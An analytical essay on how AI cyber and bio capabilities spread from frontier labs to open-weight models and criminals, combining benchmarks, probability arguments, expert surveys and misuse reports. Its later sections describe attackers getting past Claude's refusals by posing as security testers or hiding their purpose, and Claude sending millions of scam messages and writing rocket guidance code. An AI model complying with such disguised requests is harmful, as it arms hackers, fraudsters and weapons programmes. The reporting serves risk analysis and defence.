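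Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI. The model scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. On one key benchmark, it was only 3 percentage points behind Mythos 5. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If that benchmark is a fair guide, Moonshot had one within five. Moonshot's own score deserves some suspicion, but the testing company Artificial Analysis also gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model.

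Four days later Wired reported an experiment by Vals, another company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated corporate networks for models to break into, one of them reachable through a public website. In the harder scenario the model had to compromise one company to reach a second. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81 percent of the objectives on average, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87 percent) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68 percent).

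An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. An attacker could therefore afford several attempts with DeepSeek for each one with OpenAI's better model, and might close some of the performance gap by retrying. Retrying helps only if the failures are partly due to chance and defenders don't notice the failed attempts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its tests provide little evidence about whether defenders would notice.

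Later in November, the Israeli firm A Security tested models on websites with deliberately planted flaws, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. But the test did not include Anthropic's models, and every model worked inside A Security's own system and received the same list of leads. A good system can make up for some of a model's weakness at planning, where open models are presumably further behind.

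These tests show that the gap between open and closed models grows with task difficulty. Open models are level with some closed models at finding ordinary flaws in websites, roughly half a year behind on a broad range of tasks, and furthest behind at attacking hardened software or moving through several networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap on the hardest tasks, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

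### Small models on cheap hardware

Kimi K3 needs two servers, which most individuals can't afford, but smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studied the trend using results for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face. The model size needed to average 35 percent across six tests fell about tenfold in a year.

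Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the same rate applied to the best models, a model as good as K3 would need 280 billion parameters after a year and 28 billion after two. At half a byte each, 28 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. It is very uncertain whether the rate does apply to the best models, because the trend comes from much weaker ones. The best model in Puri's data averaged only 52 percent. Puri also notes that many people suspect developers of tuning their models to such tests. A small model may also lack the detailed knowledge that a hard attack needs, even when its average score is high.

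Small models may already be enough for some crimes. Puri estimated the computing power needed to repeat past cases with models of under 30 billion parameters. The cases included a network of automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions. Most could be repeated on a single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would cover the upper estimate for every case.

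These crimes mostly require large amounts of believable text, images and speech, so small models are plausibly enough to carry them out. Puri cites an experiment in which a model with only 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. But the simulation measured the hardware a campaign would use, not whether the campaign would succeed. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough.

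### Does a matching score mean matching usefulness?

A model can do well on tests and still be of little use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. It may well have been of little use to criminals too. But the paper says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable, so there is less reason now than in 2025 to discount open models' test scores.

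A test on real software supports the same conclusion. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos.

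Comparisons with public models also miss part of the frontier. In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, beat the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. A laboratory may also have a better model that it hasn't announced. If so, the most dangerous abilities take longer to spread than the usual figures suggest, because they appeared earlier than the public record shows.

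Developers can also deliberately weaken a model before releasing it. Moonshot removed dangerous cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which by its own account lowered the model's cybersecurity performance by 9.5 percentage points. The score still rose from 33 to 81, which Moonshot attributes to better programming data. This is a serious problem for filtering, since every developer wants its models to be good at programming. Filtering might work better for skills that depend on rare facts than for those that grow out of ordinary programming, but Moonshot's result can't show whether it does.

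### From laboratories to criminals

Most of the evidence is about what well-funded Chinese laboratories can build. Criminals benefit only when a laboratory publishes the weights, and laboratories can change the delay before release at short notice. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six months. But if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, by choice or under government limits, they could stay close to the frontier while criminals fell years behind.

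Criminals take an interest soon after a model's weights are released. In Axios' *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, the security consultant Jason Baker said that about a week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past its restrictions. He added that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had found in real use weren't very good. Downloading a model is easy, but a gang also has to pay for servers, build tools around the model and recognise when its output is wrong. None of these studies measures how long that takes.

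Some actors don't have to wait for open weights. A criminal with an ordinary account can use a closed model the day it goes on sale, and a state that steals the weights might have the model before the public knows it exists.

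## How risk grows with the number of holders

If a capability reaches hundreds of new holders within a year, the danger presumably grows too, and a little probability theory gives a first guess at how fast. Suppose each of n holders has the same small chance p of causing a disaster, and no holder's behaviour affects another's. One holder causes no disaster with probability 1 − p, so all n of them cause none with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

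1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.001, the chance is about 1% for 10 holders, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders, then it levels off as it approaches 100%. Cutting the number of holders from 100 to 50 roughly halves the risk, but cutting it from 10,000 to 5,000 leaves the risk above 99%.

Risk grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of holders. If p is each holder's chance of causing a disaster per year, 100 holders over ten years carry the same risk as 1,000 holders over one year. A shorter capability lag therefore adds risk, even if the same parties would eventually have got the capability anyway.

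### Testing the assumptions

The figure of one in a thousand is invented, and the true figure is probably much lower for the worst disasters, because far more people have access to dangerous things than want to kill with them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment, but he gives no data for this. At exactly one in a million, the risk would be 0.1% for a thousand people picked at random and 63% for a million.

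People who hold powerful models aren't a random sample of the population. Someone who downloads a model with its refusals removed is probably more likely than average to want something the refusals would have blocked, even if most such people are hobbyists and researchers. The share of holders who would cause a disaster also depends on what counts as one. Many more people would extort money from a hospital than would release a plague, because extortion is profitable.

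Holders differ from one another as well. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 holders each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the other ten each have a one in 20 chance. The overall risk is 46%. Cutting off 500 of the safer holders only lowers it to 43%, but cutting off the ten dangerous ones lowers it to 9%. If leading laboratories and their approved customers get a capability first and criminals get it last, the late arrivals add more risk per head. (The order could also work the other way. Some early holders are states, which can do more damage than a gang, and early attackers face defenders who haven't prepared.)

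It isn't obvious what counts as one holder. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup leaders at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. A list of nuclear powers would have shown the Soviet Union as one holder before, during and after the coup. Counting an AI company with thousands of employees and contractors as one holder could similarly miss a change in who controls its AI.

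The holders' risks are also not independent, because the model they all have might not be good enough to help anyone cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this, and a 10% chance that the model gives each holder a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster. Each holder's average chance is still one in a thousand. With 10 holders, the overall risk is still about 1%. With 1,000, it is 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if the risks were independent, and adding more holders cannot raise it further.

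This is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected number of disasters among 1,000 holders is one in both cases. If the holders are independent, disasters tend to happen one at a time. When their risks are correlated, there is a 90% chance of no disasters and a 10% chance of about ten, and a country would probably find ten at once harder to survive. Imitation also bunches attacks together. Bostrom expects that after one easy nuclear attack, everyone would know it was possible and more people would try it.

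Attacks should also prompt better defences, which would lower p for later attackers. Bostrom thinks that the ruin of a few cities would create strong public support for drastic prevention. But such learning can't prevent the first disaster unless smaller attacks come first, and it can be slow. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom concedes, however, that governments dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer.

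### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's main concern is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that even a tiny probability p of misuse by each holder would be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far through luck, and gives the atomic bomb as an example of that luck.

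In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

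Szilard would want to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread it. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it anyway. Banning the ingredients would mean confiscating glass, batteries and metal. Before long, hundreds of people, including extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen, would each destroy a city. They wouldn't need to cooperate or even know of one another.

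Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

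In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom calls the case where destruction becomes easy for small groups a Type-1 vulnerability. He treats technologies that tempt powerful states to strike first as a separate case. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that year, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

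Today's hacking models probably fall short of this standard. Breaking into company networks does a lot of damage, but far less than killing 15% of humanity. A model that made it easy to create a pandemic would fit the standard much better.

Bostrom considers four remedies:

1. *Restrict technology.* He thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.
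2. *Change people's motives.* He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.
3. *Police far more effectively.* States would stop attackers before they acted.
4. *Govern globally.* No state could refuse to take part, or use the technology destructively itself.

The estimate for changing motives is surprisingly low because it is uncertain how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number is between one and 10,000, and equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the original number would have been enough and half of it would not. A factor of two spans about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so the chance of this is about 7.5%. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of holders once access is very wide.

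So he relies mainly on policing and global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings as they come in, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He also suggests milder steps, such as screening the staff of certain biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Offering an AI model as a monitored service, without publishing its weights, is much the same approach.

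An obvious objection is that the surveillance could do more harm than it prevents. Bostrom accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and that even an unused system would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and argues that one built carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one built in a panic. That could be true, but whether the surveillance is justified depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and he gives no probability.

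Another objection is that governments could wait until a specific danger appears. He answers that they might then have only days, far too little time to build such a system or negotiate a treaty. This is convincing for a sudden discovery in biology, but less so for a capability that improves over several model generations while governments test each one.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom, distrust this style of argument. They ask for scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind the claims, and find that new risks usually look a lot like old ones. They still accept that governments, criminals and other groups could do terrible damage with AI. Their request for scrutiny is a fair challenge to the easy nukes story, whose conclusions all depend on fictional physics.

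### The unilateralist's curse

Disaster can also come from holders who all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, but will do so only if they believe it serves the common good. Each member's estimate of the benefit equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is actually harmful, the member with the most optimistic error may still take it, even if the group's average judgement is excellent.

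Imagine that five developers have similar models that would be harmful to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41%.

If each of 20 developers independently has a 10% chance of taking a harmful step by honest mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. The formula is the same as before, with p now the chance of an honest mistake. Such a mistake is worse when nobody can undo it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

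Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the design and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. It may be too soon to say whether they were wrong. Thomas Austin's case is easier to judge. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but his release of them in 1859 was enough to start a plague.

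The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which members of such a group hold back enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a law or a vote. A majority vote works well in the example because at least three of the five developers would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would create a different problem, because it could block good releases. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

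These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same test and it missed a danger, they would all be wrong. With perfectly correlated errors, the chance of a harmful release is 10%, however many developers there are. If the five shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%.

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also undermine majority voting as a remedy. When everyone makes the same mistake, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.9% when their errors are independent. It would therefore help to put developers' models through several different sets of tests before a vote.

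Errors are probably most correlated when they come from gaps in the science, such as a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to test for. They are probably less correlated when they come from differences in caution or values. A company that is running out of money may read the same test results more hopefully than a rich one. In the model, everyone acts for the common good, so commercial motives would also raise each developer's chance of a harmful release above 10%. Developers also influence each other. Once one has published a model, the next can argue that publishing a similar one adds little risk.

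Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions already deal with many such cases. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite early warning signs, because later trials can catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three groups. The drug example fits a model offered as a service, which can still be withdrawn if later checks find problems, but not a model whose weights have been published.

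History is a more awkward problem for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks like him often seem to have done good, a point that an online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some bias towards action helped. But they don't count the good and bad cases, so it is hard to know how much weight the historical record deserves.

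### When there are too few holders

The arithmetic so far implies that fewer holders are safer, and that one would be ideal if nothing else mattered. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else. But he also warns that if a bad ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that would show it was wrong, and nobody outside it would have the power to object.

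Another example with invented numbers combines the two dangers. Suppose a sole holder has a 5% chance of using its model to seize lasting power, and each additional holder of similar strength halves that chance. Each holder also has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. The combined risk is about 5% with one holder, less than 1% with six and 9.5% with 100. The figure of six depends on the invented numbers, but if both dangers are real, the safest number of holders is probably somewhere between one and everybody.

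However, only holders of similar strength can do much to check one another. A thousand people running a small model at home would do little to restrain a government with tens of thousands of AI chips, and some of those people might be dangerous. Spreading a model widely could therefore increase the risk of misuse without much reducing the risk of domination.

### How experts ranked the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, more than $100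 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a similar scale.

Misuse, competition and concentrated power all came among the five most severe risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practice continues (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
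| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

The severity scores are practically tied and the intervals overlap, so the order means little. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the rows partly compare different groups of people. The number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and 23.5% included power centralisation.

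The categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with a chatbot, so the rating can't show whether fewer holders would reduce the risk. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than tyranny. The experts also gave their ratings months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

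The percentages are the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The experts' ranking of the risks is better evidence about priorities than their percentages are. They considered misuse, racing and concentrated power about equally serious.

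The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution against putting these results into the formula, because they never asked about the combined chance and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%.

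## What malicious users have gained so far

Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given holder causes a disaster. But there is a growing record of people using AI models for crime, spying and weapons work, and a little experimental evidence on how much the models help. Most of the record describes what people did with a model, but judging the danger of wide access also requires some idea of what they would have managed without one.

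### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is an advantage over other tools, so when a task either succeeds or fails, it can be written as a ratio:

uplift = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success with other tools).

An uplift of 1 means that the model made no difference. Marginal risk is broader, because a model may also attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, or make each success more damaging. It is the expected harm in a world with the model minus the expected harm in a world without it:

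marginal risk = N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀.

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt fraud even without a model, each with a 5% chance of success, and a model raises that chance to 7%. The uplift is 1.4, and the model causes 20 extra successful frauds. A provider that caught all of them using the model would report 1,000 cases of misuse. If the model also led another 1,000 people to attempt fraud, with the same 7% chance, the uplift would still be 1.4, but there would be 90 extra successful frauds.

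The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what malicious users could do without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who claims an open-weight model is dangerous should first establish what harm people can already do with existing tools, such as search engines, and what defences are already in place. The next steps are to present evidence of what the model adds and to consider how easily defenders could respond. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added. The baseline also changes as models spread. Claude might help a criminal much more than a search engine would, but hardly more than a DeepSeek model that is free to download.

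Counting cases of misuse therefore doesn't measure how much malicious users have gained from AI. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures show what the users wanted from Claude, but not whether the malware worked or whether they could have bought something just as good on a criminal forum. The count would also rise if Anthropic got better at catching people, and fall if criminals moved to models they could run themselves.

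### A trial with 153 novices

The clean way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial was a type used in gene therapy, which isn't known to cause disease.)

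Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to work out which materials to ask for. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

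Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without AI (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered students, but the results clearly don't show that AI gave them the skills of a virologist.

Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with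 AI hindering people modestly or helping them a lot, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped at least somewhat. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

Participants had trouble getting good answers for the harder work. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. People with AI lost some confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

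The trial does not rule out substantial uplift, even from the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

The trial's result is an even weaker guide to the models of 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only during the trial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Opus 4 as well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous biology, but adds that Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This assessment concerns skilled users, not novices, but it suggests that a result from the models of 2025 may not hold for their successors.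 Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and users have had another year of practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Some of these difficulties will probably remain as models improve, however. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and set one up. Improved written advice doesn't supply equipment, and it may help only a little with poor manual skills.

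### Scientists with state backing

Someone with a laboratory and a doctorate already has more of what it takes to make a biological weapon than a novice does. All five biological cases in Anthropic's September report involve working scientists who got around the company's ban on use from their countries. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and locations, and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. The same research can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and some of the scientists may not know what their institution plans to use it for.

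In the most worrying case, in May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer had set it up to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Because the scientists had a substitute for Claude, the block reduced their overall access to AI much less than their access to Claude.

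Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the dangerous parts from the stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. A user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two further researchers designed toxins and venom compounds with little interference, because Anthropic built its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

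Using AI to write a grant application in an hour saves real time on paperwork, but if the slow part of a weapons programme is growing and testing organisms, faster proposals will speed it up only slightly. Help with choosing experiments and interpreting data could matter more, and Anthropic expects its models to get better at both. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

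### Break-ins with AI agents

Hackers need no laboratory, and there is much stronger evidence of what they have gained from AI. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in September. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

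As many as four of the break-ins succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be security testers working for the targets. They relied heavily on publicly available tools.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "unfounded speculation". No independent agency had confirmed the claim when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had found the attack and identified the attackers. His questions are fair because almost all public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

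The figure of 80 to 90 percent describes how the hackers divided the work between people and software, not how much AI added to what they could do. A state hacking team could perhaps have got into the same four organisations by hand, in which case AI saved it time and freed up staff. Anthropic now uses the word "uplift" for extra harm caused with AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic has no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI, so its judgments are investigators' estimates.

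By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. It described a Russian espionage group whose agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products couldn't detect it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. After breaking into one software supplier, they took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

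The hackers in these operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone with an ordinary account could use, and not its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. They mostly stole passwords, tricked employees and exploited outdated systems. Hackers used the same kinds of attack before AI, but these operations were faster and hit more victims.

Cheaper labour can lead to new victims even when attacks are no more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in skilled work and succeeds one time in ten. It is profitable only if a success brings in more than $50,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, a success needs to bring in only more than $1,000. These numbers are made up, but Anthropic describes the same effect, in which automation makes previously marginal targets worthwhile. Uplift as defined above would be exactly 1 in this example, but the marginal risk could still be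 large.

A tool called Artex shows that attackers can work at this scale without an American model. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences. On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence, nuclear and semiconductor organisations. The hackers ran Artex mainly on a DeepSeek model, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

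How much the hackers achieved is less clear. CrowdStrike told a reporter that they had compromised about 140 targets. It also said it had either confirmed a break-in or found evidence of one, with moderate confidence, at roughly 70% of the targets, so the 140 probably include some uncertain cases. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the network at only nine organisations. The increase in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the rate with Artex could exceed 1,500. Many of the extra commands may achieve nothing, but National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that one operator can now try more techniques on more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

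On 4 December the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China had probably used Artex to break into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied it, and the FBI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* notes that it remained unclear how extensive the breaches were, or whether they were more than opportunistic probing. The breaches therefore remain an allegation, though a serious one from official sources. The general trend has firmer support, because the US government's cybersecurity agency had warned earlier that week that attackers were increasingly using Artex and similar tools.

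### Weapons, scams and propaganda

In September Anthropic also described people using Claude for conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen had it write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of the requests but complied with others, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, but it has evidence that the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude and would still work if the group's account were closed.

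An account linked to Iran used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The account used public material, including military photographs and commercial satellite images, according to Financial Express' *Iran used Claude AI to target US Navy warships?*. The operator also asked for research into weaknesses in the ships' software. This falls well short of tracking warships in real time, and Iran has its own analysts who can study photographs. How much Claude helped depends on how much faster it was than those analysts and whether its recommendations were any good, and neither is public.

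Fraud is probably where AI replaces the most human labour. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. If a writer can send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 writers working every day. It still hired some people for video calls, which Claude couldn't do.

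Propagandists got less for their effort. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have engaged with most of them. Anthropic found the same in most of the influence operations it uncovered. The widest genuine reach came where state broadcasters carried the material, which suggests that propagandists were already short of audiences and not of text. (Anthropic banned several of the networks early, so some might have found readers later.)

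### Who sees misuse, and who reports it

Anthropic supplies much of this evidence because it looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. That doesn't mean criminals prefer Claude. Mint reports that hackers often prefer open models because they are free and their restrictions can be removed. The developers of those models can't see what hackers do with them, so the published cases may miss a large part of the problem and contain the least information about the models that are hardest to control.

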